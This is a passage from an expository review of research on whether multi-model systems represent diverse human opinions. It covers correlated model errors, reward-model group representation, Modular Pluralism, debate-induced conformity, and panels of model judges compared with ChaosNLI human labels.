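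Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Accurate models mostly miss hard questions, and if one wrong option is especially plausible, even independent models will tend to choose it. The chance rates assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others and that their measure ignores this.

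Their third dataset involves more subjective judgements. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings themselves. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the regression predicts a correlation of 0.65 between their errors.

This figure also needs a better baseline, because both errors contain the same human rating. Suppose two models' ratings $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the human rating $h$ are all unrelated and vary equally. The correlation between the errors is still

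$$\text{corr}(m_1-h,\; m_2-h) = \frac{\text{Var}(h)}{\text{Var}(m)+\text{Var}(h)} = \frac{1}{2},$$

where $\text{Var}(m)$ is the variance of either model's ratings. Much of the 0.65 could therefore arise even if the models had nothing in common. If the human rater had unusual opinions about what makes a good applicant, that would also count as an error that every model shares.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) reports a small exploratory check with a stricter baseline. It compares GPT-4.1's most frequent answer with those of three Claude models on 46 graduate-level questions with four options each. The baseline is stricter because its chance rate accounts for models choosing some option letters more often than others.

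| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The models usually repeated these wrong answers when asked again, so a system that treats consistency as confidence would have accepted them. But the numbers are very small, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. All four models got the same six questions wrong, but Ding notes that some questions may be ambiguous or have an incorrect answer key.

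### Do models neglect the same people?

Models that make the same factual mistakes do not necessarily leave out the same people's opinions. The résumé data show more directly how every model can pass over the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews from 20 employers. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so this does not prove that the models were unfair, but it does show that a group's coverage may improve little when its members rank people similarly.

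*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on opinions. Developers use reward models in post-training to predict which answers people prefer. If reward models favour the same groups, assistants that different developers train with them may also favour those groups.

The study used 493 of the OpinionQA questions. A reward model gives each answer option $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and Elle turned the scores into a distribution with

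$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

For each model, Elle then ranked 60 demographic groups by how closely this distribution matched their answers. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. The rankings agreed most for groups defined by income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.8), and much less for those defined by education (0.42), ethnicity (0.3) and US citizenship (0.05). If the citizenship category has only two groups, citizens and non-citizens, then five models being closer to one group and two being closer to the other would give an average of 0.05.

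The seven reward models tended to match Southerners with less formal education best, and to match some religious groups and people with more extreme political ideologies worst. The nine older language models that Santurkar and colleagues tested also represented Mormons poorly. Telling the reward models which group to represent made little difference. Three of the seven came from one developer, OpenAssistant, which may have made the rankings more alike. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024.

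Similar rankings can also arise without a shared viewpoint. A model that splits its answers almost evenly among the options will be closest to the most evenly divided groups, as when OLMo's estimates matched Mongolia. Seven such models would produce similar rankings even if they had no opinions in common.

The rankings also show how far a model is from a group but not in which direction. Suppose 50% of a religious group supports legal marijuana, and one model gives 20% while another gives 80%. The group would rank low for both models, yet their average would match it exactly. If they gave 80% and 85%, averaging would barely help. Researchers need to compare the direction of the models' deviations question by question to find out whether the same people are poorly represented across models. Some have done this with judge panels scored against human distributions.

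Reward models may also share a difficulty in scoring answers that people disagree about. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average human ratings with scores from language models, reward models and models acting as judges. All three kinds of score matched the human average less well for the answers on which raters disagreed most.

### Judges with different priorities

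*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of real differences between models. In the study, 21 models judged 50,013 pairs of answers, mostly from existing datasets of human preferences. Each model chose the better answer overall and, in separate calls, decided which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and humour.

The researchers excluded two models that were strongly influenced by the order of the answers. When two of the remaining 19 preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes (83.6% with all 21 models included). For example, the 19 models split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better, but all 19 judged the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer judged the first more insightful.

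To estimate how much each attribute mattered to a judge, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts its overall choices:

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \sigma(b + w_1d_1 + \dots + w_{87}d_{87}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $d_i$ indicates which answer has more of attribute $i$, $w_i$ is the attribute's weight and $b$ is a constant. In a simplified version of the workout example, the first plan is more insightful ($d = +1$ for insight), the second is more detailed ($d = -1$ for detail), and $b = 0$. A judge with weights of 2 for insight and 1 for detail prefers the first plan with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. If we swap the weights, the probability falls to 27%, although the judge's view of which plan has more of each attribute stays the same.

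Estimates of each judge's weights from different halves of the data were very similar, with reliabilities of at least 0.91, but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.61. Even models from the same developer had different priorities. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

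Agreement on attributes is high partly because the researchers counted an attribute only if both judges gave a definite verdict that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped, which removes many of the closest calls. Agreement was much lower on some attributes that mattered a lot. When judges preferred different answers, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which was more harmful, but only 66.0% about which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% about which was more factually accurate. So some of the disagreement over which answer is better is about facts, and in those cases at least one judge is probably wrong.

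Differences in priorities are more promising for pluralism because people also differ in their priorities. In a small test on 21 cases chosen because the models disagreed, seven people agreed on 92.8% of the attributes they compared but only 57.6% of the time on which answer was better. A panel of models with different priorities might reproduce some of the variety in human preferences, but seven raters are too few to show whether the mix of priorities among these 21 models resembles that of any population.

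One model may also be able to apply different priorities. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgements and fitted new weights to the preferences recorded in each dataset. Average agreement with held-out preferences rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved. A developer with preference data from several communities could fit separate weights for each community and use them with a single judge.

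## Experiments in which models pass text to one another

Differences between models help users only if they reach the final answer. When models exchange text, a model reads what the others wrote and then summarises it, chooses from it or changes its own answer. A minority view can be lost in any of these cases. Researchers have tried two main designs. In one, small community models write comments for a larger model to use. In the other, models debate and revise their answers.

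### How Modular Pluralism works

Feng and others introduced the best-known system of the first kind in *Modular Pluralism* (2024). They made six community models by fine-tuning copies of one small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning texts from news outlets and social media. A larger main model then uses the community models' comments in one of three ways, depending on the kind of pluralism the developers want.

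For Overton pluralism, all six community models comment on the question. The main model then uses the question and the six comments to write one response. If the question is about marijuana, one comment might stress personal liberty and another the risk to teenagers, and the response should include both.

For steerable pluralism, the main model picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute, such as "Republican", and answers with that comment in its prompt.

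For distributional pluralism, the main model answers the question six times, each time after reading a different comment. The system then averages the six sets of probabilities:

$$d(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\, p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x, m_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Here $m_i$ is the comment from community model $i$ on question $x$, and $w_i$ is that community's weight. The weights can be population shares, but the experiments used equal weights by default. The formula doesn't use the community models' own probabilities. For example, conservative Republicans split 38/43/19 on marijuana, but their model would contribute only one comment, and the main model would have to infer the split from it.

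Developers can use a commercial main model without access to its parameters, although the distributional mode needs the model's token probabilities. The researchers estimate that the six community models add about 10% to the computation if the main model has 405 billion parameters, but this estimate leaves out the main model's extra runs in the distributional mode. The community models together are more than three times the size of a main model with 13 billion parameters.

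### What the system improved in 2024

The researchers compared the system with three alternatives: the main model alone, the main model instructed to reflect diverse values and perspectives, and the main model with a comment from a single community model it had chosen. They tried six main models, including ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and several Llama models, and their developers have since replaced all six.

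*Modular Pluralism* measured Overton pluralism on 3,132 situations from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values at stake in each situation. For "taking down 4chan" (an anonymous internet forum), one such value is free speech. An entailment model, which classifies whether one sentence implies another, checked whether any sentence in the response expressed each value. The paper reports an average gain of 68.5% in coverage, the share of listed values expressed, but this is a relative gain from a low starting point. With the post-trained Llama-2 13B, coverage rose from 17.1% to 29.4%, while with the 7B version it fell from 16.8% to 15.0%. The levels also depend on which entailment model is used. The system's coverage with ChatGPT was 29.0% when measured with one and 54.9% with another.

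The first steering test measured how well the system could judge whether a given value supports or opposes an action. With Llama-2 13B, the system was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 39.9% for the instruction to be diverse. Much of this gap arose because Llama-2 could barely do the task by itself. Its average accuracy across the "support" and "oppose" cases was 51.5% alone and 54% with the instruction, and a model that always gives the same answer would get 50%. With ChatGPT, which could do the task, the instruction scored 85.1% and the whole system 85.5%. When the researchers added cases where the value could either support or oppose the action, the instruction scored 65.9% and the system 73.0%.

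A second steering test used OpinionQA, the collection of Pew questions. The main model had to give the answer most popular with a particular demographic group. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 53.1% alone to 56.4% with the community models. Across both main models in this test, the gains were largest for political parties, the groups that best match the community models' training texts.

For distributional pluralism, the researchers measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the system's answers and national survey results in GlobalOpinionQA. The distance fell by 14.9% on average, but some countries gained much more than others:

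| Main model and respondents | Alone | Told to be diverse | One community model | Six community models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Llama-2 13B, United States | 0.283 | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
| Base Llama-2 13B, Nigeria | 0.274 | 0.260 | 0.295 | 0.296 |
| ChatGPT, United States | 0.408 | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.288 |
| ChatGPT, Nigeria | 0.423 | 0.365 | 0.408 | 0.321 |

Among the seven countries shown, the average reduction was largest for Americans, at 25.8%, and smallest for Nigerians, at 9.3%. With the base Llama-2 model, the community models moved the answers further from those of Nigerian respondents, while the simple instruction moved them closer. The community models were trained mainly on American news and Reddit, so they contained little information about Nigeria.

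The last test used moral dilemmas. The system was supposed to be certain when the right action was clear and split 50/50 when it was not. The researchers chose the 50/50 target themselves rather than taking it from a survey. Averaging made over-confident models less certain, as one would expect. For the post-trained Llama-3 8B, the distance from the target fell from 0.393 to 0.329 on ambiguous dilemmas but rose from 0.012 to 0.024 on clear ones. For the base version of Gemma 7B, which was less certain to begin with, the overall distance rose from 0.167 to 0.202.

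The researchers also checked how much of the community models' writing reached the final text in the Overton mode. On average, 51.2% of the comments did, by a lenient standard that required only one matching sentence. Comments from the models trained on social media were included more often (57.7%) than those from the models trained on news (44.7%), and the researchers found no significant bias against the left, centre or right. About a third of the sentences in the final responses contained something that no community model had written.

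One of their published examples shows why that third matters. The question was about putting an injured animal out of its misery, and none of the six community comments opposed this outright. The user saw a dissenting view because the main, general-purpose model itself added that some people believe all living creatures have a right to live.

### Several models or more community data?

The system adds other models to its main model, and these were trained on texts that the main model may underrepresent. The experiments cannot separate the effect of using more models from the effect of training them on those texts. The comparison with a single community comment suggests that several comments are usually better than one, but it does not show that the comments must come from separately trained models.

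A fairer test would include one copy of Mistral-7B trained on all six collections of text and asked for six comments. Another would give the main model relevant passages retrieved from the same collections, with no community models. Asking a copy of Mistral-7B without fine-tuning to write six comments under six political labels would show how much the fine-tuning adds. It may add little, because the researchers trained each community model for only one pass over its texts, at a very low learning rate, which limits how much each copy can differ from the original model.

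Later, *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on health questions, replacing the six fine-tuned models with six roles played by Mistral-7B. Comments from the fine-tuned models covered 47.8% of the relevant values, compared with 44.2% for the six roles and 49.4% for ten roles. GPT-4o helped by selecting the most relevant roles for each situation, and longer sets of comments have more chances to mention a value. Still, one small model's comments achieved most of the coverage without any community data.

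This weakens the case for paying to train community models only for coverage. It matters less to a community that wants to control its own model, because GPT-4o chose the roles and no community had any say in the text written in those roles.

### Adding a community, including a hateful one

The strongest evidence in *Modular Pluralism* for a modular design comes from adding one model at a time. The researchers trained more community models on descriptions of cultural norms, one for each continent. Adding the Asian model to the original six reduced the distance from Japanese and Indian survey responses by 5.2% on average. Adding the African model reduced the distance from Nigerian and Kenyan responses by 6.7%. Neither addition noticeably harmed the match with other countries or required retraining the main model.

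Using the political and cultural models together raised ChatGPT's value coverage from 29.0% to 37.8%. Replacing the political models with the cultural ones lowered it to 25.8% and also made the system worse at answering as particular American groups. Developers therefore have to choose communities that suit the population they want to represent, and a model for all of Africa still represents a Nigerian very coarsely.

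The researchers acknowledge that because communities are so easy to add, somebody could train a community model on hateful social media posts and plug it in. Suppose a developer adds a seventh model for a hateful forum whose members make up 1% of the population. With equal weights, that model would contribute one-seventh of the averaged answer, or about 14%. Population weights would reduce this to 1%, but they would also shrink the influence of every small minority that the system was supposed to help. The Overton mode has no weights, and the main model that summarises the comments could restate a hateful view in more respectable language.

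The researchers ask operators to make sure that nobody has built a community model for malicious purposes. That would exclude a deliberate attack, but not a model that accurately reproduces the sincere opinions of a hateful group. To exclude that model too, operators would have to judge the views it expresses, and whoever does this also decides which unpopular but harmless communities to include. The researchers add that a badly chosen set of communities could reinforce stereotypes even if no single model is hateful.

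### A later test on health questions

Shetty and colleagues built VITAL to test whether pluralistic methods work in medicine, where religion, culture and personal values affect what people want. It contains 13,601 situations, such as refusing a vaccine, and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. They selected these from existing datasets, including Value Kaleidoscope and OpinionQA, and reused the original community models. Six of their eight main models also appeared in the 2024 experiments, so the test differs from those experiments mainly in its questions.

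The results for Overton pluralism were nearly the reverse of the earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of values covered by post-trained main models that both groups of researchers tested:

| Main model | General situations: alone | General: six community models | Health: alone | Health: told to be diverse | Health: six community models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 16.8 | 15.0 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 |
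| Llama-3 8B | 21.3 | 38.8 | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 26.5 | 37.6 | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 17.1 | 29.4 | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 19.3 | 36.3 | 20.8 | 23.7 | 18.3 |

Across all eight post-trained models, average coverage was 26.1% alone, 30.5% with the instruction to be diverse and 20.1% with Modular Pluralism. Every model had higher coverage with the instruction than with Modular Pluralism. Shetty and colleagues claim the same for base models, but their results include exceptions, such as the base Llama-3 8B, which covered 20.0% with Modular Pluralism and 16.0% with the instruction.

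Part of the system's disadvantage comes from how the researchers measured coverage. The entailment model checks one sentence at a time, so a longer response has more chances to match a value. ChatGPT wrote 11.6 sentences on average when told to be diverse, but 5.2 when it summarised community comments. A summary can also pack several arguments into one sentence, which the entailment model may fail to match with any of them. When Shetty and colleagues showed pairs of ChatGPT's answers to people and to GPT-4, the people favoured Modular Pluralism more often than GPT-4 did. But both favoured the simple instruction over the system more often than they favoured any other alternative.

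Many values seem to get lost in the summary. The community comments together covered 47.8% of the values, but the final responses covered only 15% to 25%. Some of that drop must come from length, since six comments contain far more sentences than one response. Shetty and colleagues also attribute it to the main models, which favoured comments in certain positions in the prompt and often summarised poorly. Improving the summariser might therefore help more than adding a seventh community.

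The system did relatively better at distributional pluralism. For some main models, it matched the survey results more closely than any other method, although base models without any added method generally matched them best. It also made post-trained models spread their probabilities more evenly across answers. ChatGPT's *entropy*, a measure of this spread, rose from 0.32 to 1.06. Averaging over six comments thus partly corrects the over-confidence that post-training causes, which is consistent with the 2024 results. On steering, the system did much worse than the main model alone.

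Two later methods also use VITAL. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) introduces EthosAgents, which relies on roles, and *VISPA* (2026) describes a method that selects and activates values automatically. Both measure coverage with the same entailment model as the earlier work, so anyone comparing their scores should also compare response lengths.

### Debate about cultural norms

In the systems above, the community models never read one another's comments. Debate lets models respond to each other, which could help if each has information the others lack. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries. The task was to judge whether a character's behaviour in each story followed local etiquette, broke it or did neither.

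The study used seven small models from different developers, which gave 21 possible pairs. Each model in a pair answered alone, commented on the other's answer, and answered again after reading the comments. If the two still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma-2 27B, read the debate and decided.

Debate gave more accurate answers than the models alone in 20 of the 21 pairs. For example, Llama-3 alone was right on 63.7% of the stories and EXAONE-3 alone on 63.5%, but after debating they were right on 75.4%. At least one of them had the right answer before the debate for 87.5% of the stories, so the debate did not use everything the pair knew. Ki and colleagues also found that debate made accuracy more equal across cultural groups.

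However, Gemma-2 27B, the larger model that settled disagreements, scored 79.2% without any debate, and only two of the 21 pairs matched it. A developer who can run that model may do as well by asking it alone. The models also received the relevant rule of etiquette in their prompts, which had raised their accuracy by 39% on average before any debate. The test therefore partly measures how well a model applies a rule that somebody has already written down.

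More importantly for pluralism, every story has one correct label per country. A debate that leads both models to the accepted Japanese rule about shoes counts as a success, even if many younger Japanese people ignore the rule. Ki and colleagues show that collaboration can make answers about cultures more reliable and narrow the gaps in reliability between cultures, but they do not measure whether those answers represent the range of opinion within a culture.

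### A strict judge and a lenient judge

Essay scoring is closer to a subjective task, because two competent teachers can give the same essay different marks. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared one model with a pair of debating models on 600 Korean essays and 700 English news summaries. Scores ran from 1 to 5, and the target was the average from two or three human raters.

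In the main experiment, one judge was told to be strict and the other to be lenient. They scored each text separately, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own scores, four times in all. The system averaged their final scores. The same model played both judges, and the researchers repeated the experiment with six models. They measured the root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the human score that counts large misses more heavily.

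| Who scored | Essays: mean score | Essays: error | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | – | 4.29 | – |
| One neutral judge | 3.35 | 0.644 | 3.94 | 0.682 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.973 | 3.67 | 0.884 |
| One lenient judge | 3.57 | 0.582 | 4.23 | 0.498 |
| Two neutral judges, after debate | 3.25 | 0.733 | 3.96 | 0.687 |
| Strict and lenient judges, after debate | 2.90 | 0.935 | 3.83 | 0.813 |

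The single neutral judge matched the human scores and rankings more closely than either debate. Debate between two neutral judges reduced agreement with the human raters less than debate between the strict and lenient judges, so the assigned roles explain most of the reduction. The lenient judge's scores had the lowest error, but it ranked the texts less accurately than the neutral judge, and its error may be low only because these human raters scored generously.

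Song and colleagues conclude that the strict judge dominates the debate. Their best evidence is that the final score lies below the midpoint between what the two judges would have given alone. For essays that midpoint is 3.15, but the debate ended at 2.90, and for summaries the figures are 3.95 and 3.83. They also argue that the strict instructions have a much stronger effect than the lenient ones, but that depends on the starting point. Measured from the neutral judge, the lenient instructions raised summary scores by 0.29 and the strict ones lowered them by 0.26. (The "neutral" instructions for summaries already told the judge to be strict, which probably lowered its scores.)

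Using different models for the two roles did not solve the problem. None of the four mixed pairs had a lower error than Gemma-3 27B, the best of their members, working alone. With Qwen3.5-9B as the strict judge and Gemma-3 27B as the lenient one, the error on essays was 1.143, more than twice the 0.528 for Gemma alone. Some individual results differed from the averages. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, scored both kinds of text more accurately after a neutral debate with itself than alone.

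The strict and lenient versions of Qwen3.5-9B initially scored the essays about one point apart, but after a single exchange the gap was only 0.09. Both scores were by then far below the human one. A developer who looked only at the final scores would not see the initial disagreement and would conclude that the essay was easy to judge.

The researchers averaged the human raters' scores before comparing them with the models' scores, so these results do not show how much the raters disagreed. If one teacher gives an essay 2 and another gives it 4, a pair of models that both answer 3 gets a perfect score.

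### How discussion removes disagreement

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, tracked this loss of disagreement round by round. Seven models from seven providers judged whether pieces of computer code were correct, first separately and then after reading one another's verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning. On the 291 pieces for which every model gave a readable answer in every round, the models were unanimous on 39.5% before discussion and 95.2% after one round. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved to the majority's side.

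The judges might have been persuading one another with good arguments, so Shu repeated the second round with less information:

| What the judges saw before answering again | Share of the full rise in unanimity |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other judges | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with standard reasons | 69% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts and reasons | 100% |

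Asking the models to look again, without showing them anything, produced most of the agreement, and the reasons added very little. When the verdicts shown to the judges were random, 89.5% of the judges that changed their own verdicts still moved towards the majority.

More than half of the original 600 pieces of code dropped out because at least one judge's answer was unreadable. The panel was closely split on a disproportionate share of these, so the results describe fairly easy cases. Code also has a right answer, so agreement is desirable if the judges agree on that answer. But by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous, whereas before the discussion at least one judge had dissented in two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions.

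On a subjective question, this kind of agreement would be a failure even if no model had made an error. If ten models split 6/3/1 on marijuana, in the same proportions as the public, and all adopt the majority's answer after a discussion, the views of 40% of the public disappear from the answers. Averaging the answers afterwards cannot recover those views, whatever the weights.

Other experiments found a weaker pull towards the majority. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that when three models began with a 2–1 split and ended up unanimous, they chose the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. Picking one member's answer at random would have produced the majority's answer 67% of the time. Across many questions, the minority's answer is therefore moderately underrepresented, but each user of such a system still sees complete agreement.

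That agreement is also poor evidence that the answer is correct. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), the models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions. After three rounds of debate, they all agreed on the same wrong answer for 469 of them (23.9%).

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared models with people as judges of debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about a little-known scientific or technological topic, and judges read the arguments. In some experiments, the judges then discussed the case among themselves. Reading the arguments raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the results for model judges were mixed.

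Only the second stage resembles multi-model collaboration. The researchers gave some model judges a true background belief and others a false one, so that panels would start divided. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time during the discussion, and those in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. If every panel began with a 2–1 split, these rates would reduce the minority's average share from 33% to about 30% without the consensus requirement and to about 19% with it. The requirement therefore seems to harm minority views much more than the discussion itself does.

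When panels were forced to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Simple voting without discussion did better. Human judges who had read the arguments did not become more accurate by talking to one another. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

In panels of seven drawn from five OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas in panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Minority judges in the mixed panels were also more likely to change their answers when they were wrong (27.8%) than when they were right (11.1%), while the reverse was true in the panels of identical models. This is some of the best evidence that variety among models improves a discussion, but Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in the mixed panels different demographic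 personas, so the improvement may not come from the models alone. Every question also had a true answer, so it counted as a gain when a wrong minority gave way. It would not count as one on a matter of opinion such as marijuana, where no minority would be wrong.

People also change their minds in discussions, so a system might reasonably aim for the opinions they would hold after hearing each other out. To do this, models would have to change their answers for the reasons that would move people, but Shu's judges changed theirs almost as readily when they saw no reasons.

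A developer can avoid most of this loss by saving each model's first answer before any exchange and using those answers to estimate how opinion is divided. The models can still read one another's answers afterwards to correct factual mistakes or explain their positions more clearly. For code, Shu similarly advises running any outside check before the judges see each other's verdicts or take a second look.

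## Panels of model judges compared with many human raters

A *panel* is a set of models that answer the same item separately. A developer can form one by saving each model's first answer. Researchers need items that many people have labelled to see how well a panel's answers reflect people's. Such datasets are rare, and the early arguments for panels were not based on them.

The case for panels dates from 2024, when Pat Verga and colleagues published *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Developers often use a large model as a "judge" to mark other models' answers. According to Kohli, Verga and colleagues found on six datasets that a panel of smaller, varied models did better than one large judge. The models are now old, but people still often argue that models from different developers should make different mistakes, so a vote should cancel them out.

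### A dataset with 100 labels per item

*ChaosNLI*, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal published in 2020, contains labels from 100 people for each item. Most of it concerns *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). For example, given "A man is playing a guitar on a street corner" and "The man is hoping for tips", some readers would say the second sentence follows from the first, and others would say it is merely possible.

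Two of the three parts, MNLI and SNLI, have this format. In the third, AlphaNLI, people read two observations and choose the more plausible of two explanations for what happened in between. Each part has about 1,500 items.

With 100 labels, researchers can check how often a panel picks the most common human answer, which measures reliability if we treat that answer as correct. They can also compare the spread of the panel's answers with the spread of the human answers, which measures representativeness.

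### Nine judges against the best one

In May 2026, Kohli tested nine judges from seven developers on 1,000 items from each part. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A third of the items came from those people disagreed on least, a third from the middle and a third from those they disagreed on most. Each judge gave one label per item, and the majority label became the panel's label.

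| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective votes, nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, ten simulated people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

The panel led on MNLI by two items in 1,000, fewer than the 11 on which the vote was tied. On the other two parts, the best single judge was clearly more accurate than the panel.

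This is compatible with the 2024 result because, according to Kohli, Verga and colleagues compared their panels with the average judge, and a panel can beat its average member but still lose to its best one. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat the average by 4.5 points. Voting cancels some errors specific to individual judges but lets weaker judges outvote the strongest.

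The best judge is also hard to identify in advance. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, but Kohli could identify them only by using human labels for the same items on which they were scored. A developer without human labels might reasonably still choose the panel.

Kohli estimated how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for items with little, moderate and strong human disagreement. He then predicted how independent judges would do by simulating votes in which each judge erred at these rates, independently of the others. The real panel fell 22 points short of this prediction on MNLI. Even when all nine judges agreed, they differed from the most common human answer 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

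Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.60, higher than the 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to misjudge the same items. Asking the judges to reason before answering also reduced the effective votes, to 1.94. Among the more sophisticated voting methods, those that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

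Kohli simulated the human raters by drawing ten labels at random for each item from its 100 human labels, so the simulated people are independent on any given item. They still count as fewer than ten effective votes because some items divide people more than others, so everyone is more likely to miss the most common answer on the same items. Nine such people would count as about 5.5 votes on MNLI, 4.6 on SNLI and 3.9 on AlphaNLI under the effective-votes formula. The model judges therefore fall well short of people, but by less than a comparison with nine fully independent voters would suggest. Real annotators might do slightly worse than simulated ones because a person who labels many items brings the same habits to each.

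All these figures count a minority's answer as an error. All nine judges were marked wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, but on average 35.3% of people had given the panel's answer to those items. In an appendix, Kohli instead compared the distribution of the nine votes with the distribution of the 100 human labels. The panel was least representative on the items where people disagreed most. The average total variation distance was 0.19 on the third of items with the least disagreement, 0.26 on the middle third and 0.35 on the third with the most. Even on an item that split the public evenly three ways, the votes of nine randomly chosen people would be at an average distance of only about 0.18 from the public's distribution.

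### How many people a panel is worth

In September 2026, Li and colleagues mainly tested whether the distribution of model judges' labels matched the distribution of human labels. They used 32 judges from ten developers, including recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6. Each judge gave one label per item, and they compared the share of judges who chose each label with the share of people who chose it.

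They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would have the same squared error. If people split 60/30/10, the expected squared error of $m$ random people is $0.54/m$, so a panel with a squared error of 0.18 on that item would be worth three people. Li and colleagues did the same calculation over all the items in each part. The figures for one judge below follow from their formula for averaging, and the last row is an extrapolation:

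| Worth in randomly chosen people | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average judge | 1.05 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| All 32 judges | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Unlimited judges of the same kind | 2.39 | 3.99 | 3.66 |

The full panel's squared error was 34% to 45% of the average judge's, which makes its typical distance from the human distribution about 33% to 42% shorter. The panel was therefore more representative than an average judge, though the judge whose answers lie closest to the human distribution would be harder to beat. The gain in reliability was smaller, as the majority vote beat the best single judge only on SNLI, by 86.5% to 85.3%.

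The first 32 judges provided almost all the available gain. Doubling the panel to 64 similar judges would add the equivalent of about a tenth of a human rater. A consistent bias towards particular labels accounted for at most 11% of the panel's squared error. Most of the rest came from judges differing from the human raters in the same direction on the same items.

A panel can have a low squared error without expressing minority views. On an item where people split 60/30/10, a program that always gives the most common human answer has a squared error of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, so it is worth about two people. On an item where people split 90/10, it is worth nine. A panel worth 2.3 people may therefore be good at guessing the majority's answer without reflecting much of the disagreement.

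Li and colleagues also had a different panel of 32 model judges decide whether online comments were toxic, a task closer to a question of values. Each of the 1,000 comments had at least 50 human votes. The panel was equivalent to only 1.49 human raters. The drop may be partly due to the different judges and the deliberate inclusion of many contested comments, so the result doesn't prove that panels do worse on values than on language.

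### Replacing strong judges with weaker ones

The choice of judges can matter more than their number. Li and colleagues examined every possible panel of five and of seven judges on all three parts of ChaosNLI and on the toxicity task. They started with the judges that had the highest individual accuracy, the panel a developer might naturally choose, and replaced at most two of them.

On MNLI, the five most accurate judges were Kimi K3, Kimi K2.5, o4-mini, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-plus. Moonshot developed three of them. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked only 18th and 24th in accuracy, but substituting them for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.7-plus raised the panel's accuracy from 73.25% to 74.05% and its worth from 2.13 people to 2.55. The new panel matched people better than all 32 judges together.

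The panel's squared error fell from 0.2135 to 0.1781. The new judges were individually less accurate, which increased the error by 0.0044, but they shared fewer errors with the judges that stayed, which reduced it by 0.0398.

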